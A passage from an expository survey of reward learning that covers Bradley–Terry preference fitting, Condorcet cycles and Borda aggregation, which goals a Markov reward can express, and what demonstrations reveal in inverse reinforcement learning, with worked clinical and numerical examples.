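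If exact Bradley–Terry scores exist, they agree with every majority, so zero cycle sums rule out Condorcet cycles. But data without a Condorcet cycle can still have nonzero cycle sums, and Bradley–Terry scores fitted to such data can get the order wrong. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds are e for A over B, e for A over C and 5e for B over C, where e is a small positive number. Every majority is correct, but the cycle sum is e + 5e − e = 5e.

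In the paper's model, the log-odds of a choice are the difference in value multiplied by the attention annotators give to it. The multipliers here are e for A and B, e/2 for A and C, and 5e for B and C. This might happen if B and C are short, so annotators quickly spot what is wrong with C, while A is long and takes effort to check.

Bradley–Terry training picks the scores that make the observed choices most likely. At those scores, each response has as many predicted wins as actual wins, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. When log-odds are small, a probability is approximately 1/2 plus a quarter of the log-odds, so matching wins amounts to matching sums of log-odds. If people compare all three pairs equally often and C scores 0, the scores a and b of the other two responses satisfy

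(a − b) + a = e + e, and (b − a) + b = −e + 5e.

The solution is a = 8e/3 and b = 10e/3. Although most annotators correctly prefer A to B, the fit ranks B higher because B's large margin over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. This reversal persists until e exceeds roughly 0.63, when the fit ranks A first again. At e = 0.4, for example, about 60 per cent of annotators choose A over B, but the exact fit gives A a score of about 0.98 and B about 1.11, and so predicts that only 47 per cent will.

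The order also depends on how many comparisons of each pair the developer collects. If people compare A with B w times as often as they compare each other pair, the same calculation gives a − b = (2w − 4)e/(2w + 1). When w is greater than 2, the fit puts A first, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

### How likely a cycle is

Liu and colleagues prove that Condorcet cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. In their simplest model, at least three annotators each rank n responses at random, with every ranking equally likely. The probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. They prove a bound of the same form for the Luce model, in which an annotator picks her first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then her second from the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay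 between two fixed positive limits, so no response can become overwhelmingly better than the others as n grows.

Suppose three annotators rank the responses and every ranking is equally likely. Any three responses then form a cycle in 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings, or one in 18. If n responses are divided into n/3 separate triples, the triples are independent, so the chance that none is cyclic is (17/18)^(n/3). For 300 responses this is about 0.3 per cent, so a cycle somewhere is almost certain. But on average 17 out of 18 triples are free of cycles, however many responses there are. Liu and colleagues simulated all possible mixes of the six rankings of three responses and found that about 6 per cent were cyclic.

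The theorem's assumptions also limit what it shows about a whole population. If an annotator ranks responses in the order their alarms ring in the derivation of Bradley–Terry, the result is a Luce ranking. The probability that she ranks A above B is then the Bradley–Terry probability, so one set of scores reproduces the preferences of the whole population. The cycles arise because the theorem fixes the number of annotators while the number of responses grows. On some close pairs, a small panel's majority will by chance differ from the population's, and some of these reversals create cycles. With a fixed set of responses of unequal weight, a large enough panel would almost certainly have no cycles. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt that one score can match every majority in a small panel, but much weaker evidence that a population's preferences have no score. Real populations may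 well have cycles for other reasons, such as the three opposed rankings above.

A cycle also matters less if it involves only poor responses. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with between 51 and 53 per cent of the vote. A score that ranks the fourth response first is enough to choose the best one. Under their random models, a response that beats all the others also becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows, though far more slowly. With three annotators, its probability falls roughly as 1/√n. They see this as a reason to consider Nash learning, which trains on the preference probabilities without fitting a score.

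### What an even split can mean

Suppose half of annotators choose each of two treatment plans. The plans may be equally good, or one may contain a dangerous drug interaction that annotators overlooked. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the plans equal scores either way. The full model in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* sets the log-odds equal to

default + attention × difference in value,

where the default covers influences such as the order of presentation or a liking for familiar formats. With no default, the log-odds are zero if either the attention or the difference is zero.

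Passive labels, which record only what annotators chose, cannot separate these quantities. Log-odds of 1.1 fit a difference of 1 with attention 1.1 as well as a difference of 11 with attention 0.1. Without defaults, any values that rank each pair as the majority of its labels does will fit, given suitable attention for each pair. With unrestricted defaults, any values at all will fit, because the default can account for the rest of the log-odds. Collecting more labels makes the log-odds estimates more precise but does not show how to divide them among the three quantities. Zero cycle sums do not show this either. For example, if annotators give every concise response the same bonus, exact Bradley–Terry scores exist but include the bonus.

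Some of the missing information may lie in how long people take to choose. The same paper reanalyses an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew how much closer one bar was than the other. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the signed difference, but only 0.0001 bits about its size. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Participants also varied sixfold in how sensitive their choices were to the difference. Judging a treatment plan is much harder than judging angles, however, and an annotator who never suspects a drug interaction may not slow down to consider it.

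An even split may also hide disagreement. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that data with one comparison per annotator look the same whether everyone is indifferent or two equal camps feel strongly in opposite directions. Under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of preferences.

### Pooled annotators and the Borda count

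When annotators disagree, a fitted score combines their preferences by a rule the developer may not have chosen deliberately. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the response to the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a separate, unrestricted score for each response.

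The proof again uses the fact that, at the best fit, each response's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. If we count a comparison of a response with itself as half a win, every response has the same opponents. Against the same opponents, a response with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate. So A scores higher than B exactly when A's actual win rate is higher.

Suppose three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer each response to each of the others, each response's average share, and the Bradley–Terry scores with C set to 0.

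| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | 0 |

A beats both others by majority vote, but B has the higher score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to select a majority winner among the known faults that Bradley–Terry training inherits from Borda. The reversal in the attention example has the same cause, since at e = 0.4 the average win rate is 60 per cent for A and 64 per cent for B. The fit treats the disagreement here the same way it treats the uneven attention there.

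B may be the better choice for this group, since nobody ranks it last, while two of the five annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, and report the usual criticism that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones. Its other defects are harder to defend. If the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A would have scored higher than B, so the order of two responses depends on which others are included. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, and adding paraphrases of C would raise B's average further. Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three who favour A claimed to rank B last, A would have the highest score.

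Some developers change the rule by replacing the votes on each pair with a single majority label before training. The resulting scores rank responses by how many majority contests they win, which would put A first here. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can also restore agreement with majorities.

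Neither change makes the score track average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider whether a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions should mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it, while the others gain 20. Mentioning the grant has an average utility of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, but it wins only 20 per cent of comparisons and gets the lower score. If the low-income students gained only 1 unit, the average would be −0.6 but the comparisons would be the same, so no method that uses only these comparisons can tell the two cases apart. (The averages also assume that units of utility mean the same for different people, which the gamble scale cannot establish.) Except for some unusual distributions, the fitted order matches average utility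 if individual departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about ordinary advice.

Pooling judgments made under different instructions has similar effects to pooling judgments from different people. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the combined data does not tell a reward model which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher 3.7 per cent of the time, the model trained on helpfulness data 52.4 per cent and the model trained on both 25.1 per cent. They then trained a model that gives each response a distribution of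 scores, and ranked responses by a low point in that distribution. This penalises responses on which the criteria conflict. It ranked the harmful answer higher 13.4 per cent of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the single-score model trained on both.

In practice, a reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others, and the Borda result holds only approximately. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that, when scores are weighted sums of fixed features, the best fit can rank one response below another even though every annotator prefers it. This happens because the parameters that would correct this pair fit the other comparisons worse. It cannot happen with unrestricted scores, since a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher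 Borda count. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove a related result for classes of scores typical of neural networks. When two responses are so similar that the network can barely separate their scores, the training loss can be close to its minimum while their order is still wrong.

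## Which goals over time a reward function can express

A clinician treating a patient for a week cares about the whole course of treatment, but a reward function assigns a number to each step. Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis holds that adding up these numbers is enough, and that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected value of "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward.

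If a goal is just one policy that picks a definite action in each state, the reward hypothesis is trivially true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a reward of +1 for the policy's action and −1 for any other makes that policy optimal. But a learner seldom finds the best policy in a complex task. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore also require the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly.

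### The axiom that time adds

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences over histories, which are finite records of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. If these preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility. The reward for each step can then be the amount by which it raises the history's utility. These rewards add up to the total rise in utility, but computing them may require remembering the whole history. Most reinforcement learning instead uses a Markov reward function, which depends only on the latest step.

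A Markov reward exists only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal discount indifference. For example, when the discount factor is 1, the clinician might compare two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads brings a day of observation followed by a quick recovery, and tails brings a slow recovery at once. The second swaps the two recoveries. The axiom requires her to be indifferent between the gambles, which differ only in which recovery the observation delays.

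With a discount factor of 0.9, the chance of heads must be 10/19 instead of 1/2. If the observation has reward r and the recoveries have utilities q (quick) and s (slow), the gambles average

(10/19)(r + 0.9q) + (9/19)s and (10/19)(r + 0.9s) + (9/19)q.

Both equal (10r + 9q + 9s)/19. In effect, the axiom requires a first step to multiply the difference between any two continuations by the discount factor, so the step may shrink the difference but not reverse it.

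Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ give every history the utility

u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(the rest),

and the average of u ranks gambles correctly. An empty history has utility 0, so only the unit of the reward is arbitrary. The discount may differ from step to step, which is more general than the constant discount in most algorithms.

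To get from histories to policies, the theorem must also assume that one policy is better than another if, from some time on, its gamble over histories is always the better one. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe this as one natural choice among several and think that researchers have barely begun to explore the others. People's choices often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but Bowling and colleagues reply that the theorem is about expressing a goal, which is distinct from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it.

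### Exactly one of two

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish three senses of "task": a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies that may leave some pairs unranked, and a similar ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each sense, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One example defeats all three. Suppose the clinician wants a patient to have an X-ray on exactly one of two days, Monday or Tuesday, and the state records only the day. Two mixed policies are acceptable (X-ray on Monday only, or on Tuesday only) and two uniform ones are not (X-ray on both days, or on neither). Tuesday follows Monday whatever she does, so the value of a policy is Monday's reward plus the discounted reward for Tuesday. The two mixed policies together collect each of the four possible rewards once, and so do the two uniform policies.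 Therefore

V(Monday only) + V(Tuesday only) = V(both) + V(neither).

If each mixed policy were better than each uniform one, the left side would be larger than the right.

Abel and colleagues state that no reward function can express the task, whatever the transition probabilities and discount factor. This is because any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without lowering its value at any step. Changing one action turns a mixed policy into a uniform one, so some uniform policy is at least as good as one of the mixed ones.

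The task violates the fifth axiom because an X-ray on Monday reverses which action is better on Tuesday. A reward function may be able to express a task without such a reversal. If the clinician wants at least one X-ray, a reward of 1 for each X-ray ranks all three acceptable policies above "neither". A reward function cannot make the three equally good, however, because the equation above implies that "neither" would then be just as good.

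For any finite environment, an algorithm can check whether any reward function expresses a given task. A policy's value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy is expected to collect it, with later visits discounted, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. Abel and colleagues ran this test on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any reward function, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that tasks like the X-ray task are not rare, although random sets are not a sample of what people want.

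### How much the past may matter

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add one of three axioms, each stronger than the last, to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. In the table, t is a first step and τ is whatever follows it.

| Axiom | What it requires | Resulting utility |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past never changes which of two futures is better | u(t, then τ) = r(t) + m(t)·u(τ), with m(t) above 0 |
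| Additivity | The past never changes how much better one future is than another | u(t, then τ) = r(t) + u(τ) |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | u(history) = φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

The first result holds because two utilities on the gamble scale that give the same ranking of gambles can differ only in their zero and unit. By memorylessness, the clinician ranks gambles over futures the same way whether or not step t comes first. The utility of a future with t in front is therefore a positive multiple of its utility without t, plus a constant. The multiple is m(t), and the constant is the reward.

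Memorylessness alone permits surprising preferences. Suppose step A has reward 1 and multiplier 0.1, step B has reward 0 and multiplier 1, and two possible futures have utilities 10 and 5. A is better than B on its own, and the first future is better than the second. Yet A followed by the better future scores 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, while B followed by the worse one scores 5. Additivity rules this out by fixing every multiplier at 1, which gives the sum of rewards in Sutton's hypothesis. A constant discount is then equivalent to a fixed chance that the process ends after each step. Path-obliviousness suits chess, where only the final position counts, but not figure skating, where the judges score the whole performance.

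Bowling and colleagues show that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if the discount may exceed 1, and to additivity if the discount is always 1. A learner that fits a plain sum of rewards to behaviour therefore assumes additivity, which is considerably stronger than assuming that the past is irrelevant to the next decision.

### Risk and competing objectives

A clinician may prefer a plan that reliably scores 5 to one that is equally likely to score 11 or 0, although the second averages 5.5. Economists model such caution with a concave function of the total. With square roots, for example, the safe plan scores 2.24 and the risky one averages 1.66. We cannot always find a new reward whose total is the square root of the old total. Suppose that each of two steps can have an old reward of 0 or 1. The old totals are 2 for (1, 1), 0 for (0, 0), and 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). As with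 the X-rays, the new totals for (1, 1) and (0, 0) must have the same sum as those for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The square roots don't meet this requirement, because √2 + √0 is about 1.41 and √1 + √1 is 2.

Skalse and Abate prove a more general result for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable history in the same order, their totals differ only in zero point and unit. A second reward therefore can't apply any of the standard risk-averse utility functions to the first reward's total. The proof relies on every sequence of states and actions being possible. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached by only one route, a second reward can transform the total in any way.

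Goals that combine several rewards face a similar limit. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward reproduces a ranking based on the expected totals of several rewards, then so does a weighted sum of those rewards. Suppose a doctor visits one of two wards each day, does equal good in either, and wants to maximise the benefit to whichever ward gets less. A sum with unequal weights ranks always visiting the same ward highest, and a sum with equal weights ranks all ways of dividing the days the same, so no weighted sum, and therefore no single Markov reward, expresses this goal.

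Even when each objective has a Markov reward, their weighted sum can lack one if the objectives have different discount factors. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes a person who each day chooses either to play, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or to work, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. Playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2, and playing for two days first is worth 3.18, so the best plan is to play for exactly one day. But the person faces the same choice tomorrow, so they play again, and go on to play forever, which is worth only 1.

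### Safety first

A goal that violates the continuity axiom also can't be expressed as a single reward. Hausner's theorem represents such preferences with a vector of utilities, but it doesn't fix the vector's length. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a condition under which two numbers are enough. The condition is that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble, meaning one with no chance of that outcome, and that preferences among safe gambles satisfy all the usual axioms. The first number is then the probability of avoiding the outcome. The second, which only breaks ties, is the expected utility given that the outcome is avoided. If preferences are also memoryless, the second number can be broken down into rewards and multipliers for single steps.

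The person who would accept no risk of death for a second candy bar has preferences of this kind. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals that allow no trade-off at all may be uncommon. Another practical difficulty is that estimated risks almost never tie exactly, so the second number would hardly ever matter.

Developers more often handle safety with a penalty or a constraint. In an example from the same paper, an agent can reach its target by a short path through an unsafe region or by a longer path around it. With a moderate penalty for time in the region, or a constraint that permits a little time there, the best path goes through the region. Under the lexicographic goal, the best path goes around it. A constraint that permits no risk gives the same result, but it would have no solution if every path carried some risk. The lexicographic goal would still select the safest path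 in that case.

Unlike lexicographic goals, constraints on averages also violate independence. Suppose a hospital has three treatments and wants to maximize average benefit while spending an average of at most $1,000 per patient.

| Treatment | Cost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 5 |
| B | $1,200 | 8 |
| C | $600 | 3 |

If every patient receives the same treatment, A is better than B, because B exceeds the budget. But if half the patients receive C, the other half can receive either A or B within the budget, and B is better: the average benefit across all patients is 5.5 with B and 4 with A. The best policy gives B to a random two thirds of patients and C to the rest, for an average benefit of 6.33 at exactly $1,000. No single reward makes this the only optimal policy. If the reward is the benefit minus 1 for every $120 spent, B and C tie, and so does every mixture of them, including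 those over budget. At any other rate, the best policy gives everyone the same treatment.

By contrast, in a finite lexicographic problem where both numbers are discounted, some policy that never randomises is optimal from every starting state. Ordinary reward functions have the same property. With constraints, the best policy may depend on where the agent is likely to start.

### What memory repairs

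A reward function can express many of these goals if the state includes more information. If Tuesday's state records whether the patient had an X-ray on Monday, a reward of 1 on Tuesday for having had exactly one X-ray expresses the clinician's goal. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should bring coffee only if someone has asked for it and has not yet received it. Adding the open request to the state makes the reward Markov, and the paper presents algorithms that learn what to add. Pitis repairs the procrastinator's plan by adding one number per objective to the state. For a cautious clinician who maximises the expected square root of the total, the state must include the total so far.

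The reply is correct for every goal that violates only the fifth axiom. If the state contains the whole history, the reward can be the change in utility at each step, which requires only the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But the number of histories can grow quickly. With two possible actions a day, there are more than a billion sequences of actions after 30 days, and a reward fitted to complete histories provides no information about a history that the learner has not seen. Abel and colleagues give this growth as a reason to study Markov rewards. A more compact option is a reward machine, which adds a small set of modes to the state and switches between them as events occur. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), it can express rewards that depend on certain patterns of past events, but not rewards that require counting how often the agent has reached a state.

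The developer also has to know which past information to include in the state. Most methods for learning a reward fit a Markov reward to the states they are given, and Skalse and Abate note that such a model will often be misspecified. If the state omits Monday's X-ray, more data will not enable the method to learn a reward that depends on it.

Memory doesn't let a reward function express goals that violate the other axioms. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and proved, for every pair, whether each can express all the rankings of policies that the other can. One of the 17 gives each complete history an arbitrary number and ranks policies by the average, which is as much as any reward with unlimited memory could do. It still cannot express the goal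 of making some outcome at least 50 per cent likely, with indifference to any further increase, because if the outcome raises the average at all, making it more likely always raises the average further. No function that gives each policy a number can represent certain lexicographic rankings.

Some goals that penalise risk belong here too. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1, and wants a high average total with little variance. With a large enough penalty on variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They add the first reward to the state, which makes this policy optimal but does not reproduce the goal's whole ranking. If the goal is the average minus four times the variance, a certain 1 is better than a certain 0, but an even chance of 0 or 1 scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, which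 is worse than a certain 0. This violates independence, so no reward function can rank gambles this way, however much history the state includes.

Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether these failures count against rewards or against the goals. A goal that prefers a certain 0 to an even chance of 0 or 1 looks mistaken. The hospital's budget does not, and it may not need to violate anything. If the limit applies to the money actually spent in a year, the hospital can treat the whole year as one history and add the remaining budget to the state. This does not work if the limit applies to expected spending.

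More expressive alternatives have their own drawbacks. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the X-ray task, one reward could count the days with an X-ray and another the days without, and a policy would be acceptable if it scored at least 1 on each. But Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive of their 17 formalisms cannot be optimised in general. The more practical ones differ in which goals they cannot express. For example, a temporal logic formula is either true or false of a history, so it cannot strictly rank three policies that each lead to a single history with certainty.

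Some goals concern what an agent could do. Skalse and Abate give the example of a robot that should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. Memory does not help, because a record of what happened need not show what was possible. In any one known environment, a developer can list the states from which return is possible and penalise the rest. But the list differs between environments, and no single Markov reward expresses the goal in all of them. A reward that is correct in a simulator can therefore be wrong in a building where a door locks behind the robot.

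## How much of a reward function demonstrations reveal

Even if some Markov reward expresses the clinician's goal, a learner must still infer it from her records. In standard inverse reinforcement learning, the learner is given the states, the actions, the discount factor and the transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another). It can estimate the clinician's policy from the records. To infer a reward from that policy, it needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person with a given reward would act.

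The simplest model is that the clinician acts optimally. By itself, this assumption rules out almost no reward functions. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including hers. To address this, Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but the records contain no evidence that the clinician's real reward has a wide margin.

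A fuller record also helps. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider a record that shows every optimal action in every state, including ties. A zero reward then fits only a clinician who uses every available action in every state. They prove that if she may break ties however she likes, the record can be too ambiguous to reveal which policies are optimal.

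### Potential shaping

Rewards that look very different can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a clinician can treat a newly arrived patient at once, or order a second X-ray and then treat. There are three states (arrived, X-rayed again, treated), the discount factor is 0.9 per step, and nothing after treatment carries a reward.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived → treated | 5 | 5 |
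| Arrived → X-rayed again | 1 | 19 |
| X-rayed again → treated | 5 | −15 |
| Return from treating at once | 5 | 5 |
| Return from a second X-ray, then treating | 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 | 19 − 0.9 × 15 = 5.5 |

Each route has the same return under Reward A and Reward B, so the second X-ray is optimal under both. But Reward A suits someone who wants patients treated and finds a second X-ray mildly useful, while Reward B seems to describe someone who loves second X-rays and hates treating patients afterwards.

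The two rewards differ by potential shaping. To shape a reward R, choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, called its potential, and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where action a leads from s to s′ and γ is the discount factor. Here Φ is 20 for "X-rayed again" and 0 for the other two states. Entering that state adds 0.9 × 20 = 18 to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts 20, which is worth 18 after discounting. In general, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the transition probabilities.

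### What three models of behaviour leave open

Real clinicians make mistakes, so many IRL methods allow for some randomness. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A noisily optimal clinician, also called Boltzmann-rational, takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. The log-odds of her choosing a over b are β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)), so Q is the score in a Bradley–Terry model, scaled by β.

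An entropy-maximising clinician instead maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random. Skalse and Abate suggest this model may describe people who avoid plans that are sensitive to mistakes. For example, a traveller may take a direct train instead of a slightly faster route because a missed connection would make the faster route much longer.

Behaviour is more informative when it includes mistakes. An optimal clinician who always treats in some state shows only that treating is best there. If a noisily optimal clinician with β = 1 treats three times in four, she also shows that the Q of treating is higher than that of not treating by ln 3, about 1.10. Such frequencies determine every difference in Q between actions in the same state. They leave one number per state open, corresponding to the potential, because adding the same amount to every Q in a state doesn't change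 the differences. With 10 states and 3 actions, behaviour leaves 10 degrees of freedom among the 30 expected rewards.

Behaviour also cannot show how an action's expected reward divides among its possible results. Suppose a drug leads to recovery with probability 3/4 and to relapse with probability 1/4. The expected reward of prescribing it is 3 if recovery is worth 4 and relapse 0, and also if recovery is worth 0 and relapse 12. A clinician would prescribe the drug equally often under either reward function.

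Skalse and Abate prove that noisily optimal and entropy-maximising behaviour determine the reward function up to shaping and this kind of redistribution, provided the learner knows β or the size of the entropy bonus. Optimal behaviour is compatible with many more reward functions, because the learner can assign any value to each state and then choose any rewards that keep the same actions best.

Random behaviour leaves some ambiguity about the reward function, but this is harmless if the learner acts in the environment where it observed the clinician and uses the same discount factor. The remaining rewards differ only by shaping and redistribution, which do not change how a reward ranks policies, so the learner can use any of them. Optimal behaviour reveals the best policies but usually not the rest of the ranking. For example, a clinician who always picks the first of three drugs may have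 the scores (3, 2, 0) or (3, 0, 2), so the learner cannot tell which drug to use when the first is out of stock.

A learner can narrow the possibilities by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as days in hospital and doses given. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies this case for entropy-maximising behaviour. If some combination of features has the same expected total under every policy, it cannot influence what the clinician does, and no number of records will be enough to determine its weight. Otherwise, exactly one set of weights fits her policy. The squared error of the estimated weights then falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations. When the model is correct and each action has only one possible result, no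 method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

A learner that only has to imitate behavior in the same environment may not need the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that copying the policy directly can achieve the same rate if a few features describe the policy. Inferring a reward is statistically preferable when the reward is simple but the policy is hard to describe.

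### When the environment changes

Suppose that a better version of the drug raises the chance of recovery from 3/4 to 9/10, and that referring the patient to a specialist is always worth 2. With the old drug, prescribing was worth an average of 3 under either reward, so both favoured it over referral. With the new one, the reward of 4 for recovery averages 3.6, and a learner using it still prescribes. The reward of 12 for relapse averages only 1.2, so a learner using that reward would stop prescribing the drug because it had become more effective.

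Two reward functions that give the same expected reward for every action in one environment can favour opposite actions in another. Skalse and Abate describe a robot on a slippery grid that, when it steps right, lands on the square to its right or on one of the two squares diagonally to the right, with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these landings, and another might give −1 for the straight one and 2 for each diagonal one. Both reverse the signs for movements to the left. Both therefore average 1 for stepping right and −1 for stepping left. If the floor dries and the robot always moves straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

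Changing the discount factor can similarly lead to different optimal policies for rewards that differ only by shaping. If the discount factor in the X-ray example rises to 0.95, reward A gives 1 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.75 for the second X-ray, still more than the 5 for treating at once. Reward B gives 19 − 0.95 × 15 = 4.75, so treating at once becomes optimal. Rewards that differ only by shaping keep the same optimal policies if only the transition probabilities change, as do rewards that differ only by redistribution if only the discount factor changes.

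Skalse and Abate prove that if the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones even slightly in a single state, two rewards can both fit the clinician's behaviour yet rank policies in the new environment in almost opposite orders. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, unless actions don't affect what happens next.

These are worst cases, and for small changes they require extreme rewards. If the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.91, shaping reverses the X-ray decision only when the potential exceeds 55, which means rewards about ten times as large as those in reward A. A learner that favours small rewards would not choose these. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards can remove some of the ambiguity. For example, if the reward depends only on the state and the action, the learner cannot confuse a preference for recovery with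 a preference for relapse after the same action. But such a restriction helps only if the clinician's real reward satisfies it, and her behaviour in one environment may not show whether it does.

### Wrong assumptions about rationality and discounting

The discussion so far has assumed that the learner's model of behaviour is correct. A learner that assumes noisy optimality but has the wrong β still recovers the right ranking of policies. For instance, assuming a β of 1 when the true value is 2 only doubles every reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only error in the noisy model that never affects the ranking. For entropy-maximising behaviour, the only such error is in the size of the entropy bonus.

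A learner that needs only the best policy can tolerate more error. Under the noisy model, it finds that policy as long as the clinician takes the best action most often in each state, however she distributes her mistakes. If the learner instead assumes perfect optimality, no departure from that assumption is safe for every possible reward.

Errors about the transition probabilities or the discount factor are more serious. Skalse and Abate find that, however small these errors are, no general guarantee limits the resulting error in how the reward ranks policies. Small errors in the observed policy can also matter if the clinician's preferences are weak. With β = 1, she treats 50.1 per cent of the time if treating is worth 0.004 more than not treating, and 49.9 per cent if it is worth 0.004 less. An error of 0.2 percentage points in the estimated frequency can therefore reverse the inferred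 preference. The resulting loss is small if she barely cares, but the learner may not know whether she does, because a strong preference combined with very noisy choices could also produce an almost even split.

Worst-case theorems do not show how large the errors usually are. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the model improves.

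Most IRL methods probably model human discounting incorrectly. They give a reward t steps away the weight γ^t, but studies of behaviour suggest that a hyperbolic weight, such as 1/(1 + t), describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person who can buy a gym membership (reward −1), exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (30), or go home at any point before exercising (0). At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so buying the membership looks worthwhile. Once she has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

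What she does depends on how she handles this conflict. If she sticks to her original plan, she buys the membership and exercises. If she does not foresee her change of mind, she buys it and goes home. If she does foresee it, she never buys it. Suppose a learner sees her buy the membership and go home, and assumes she is acting optimally with ordinary discounting. If going home is worth 0, the learner must conclude that buying a membership she won't use is worth at least 0 to her, when it is actually worth −1.

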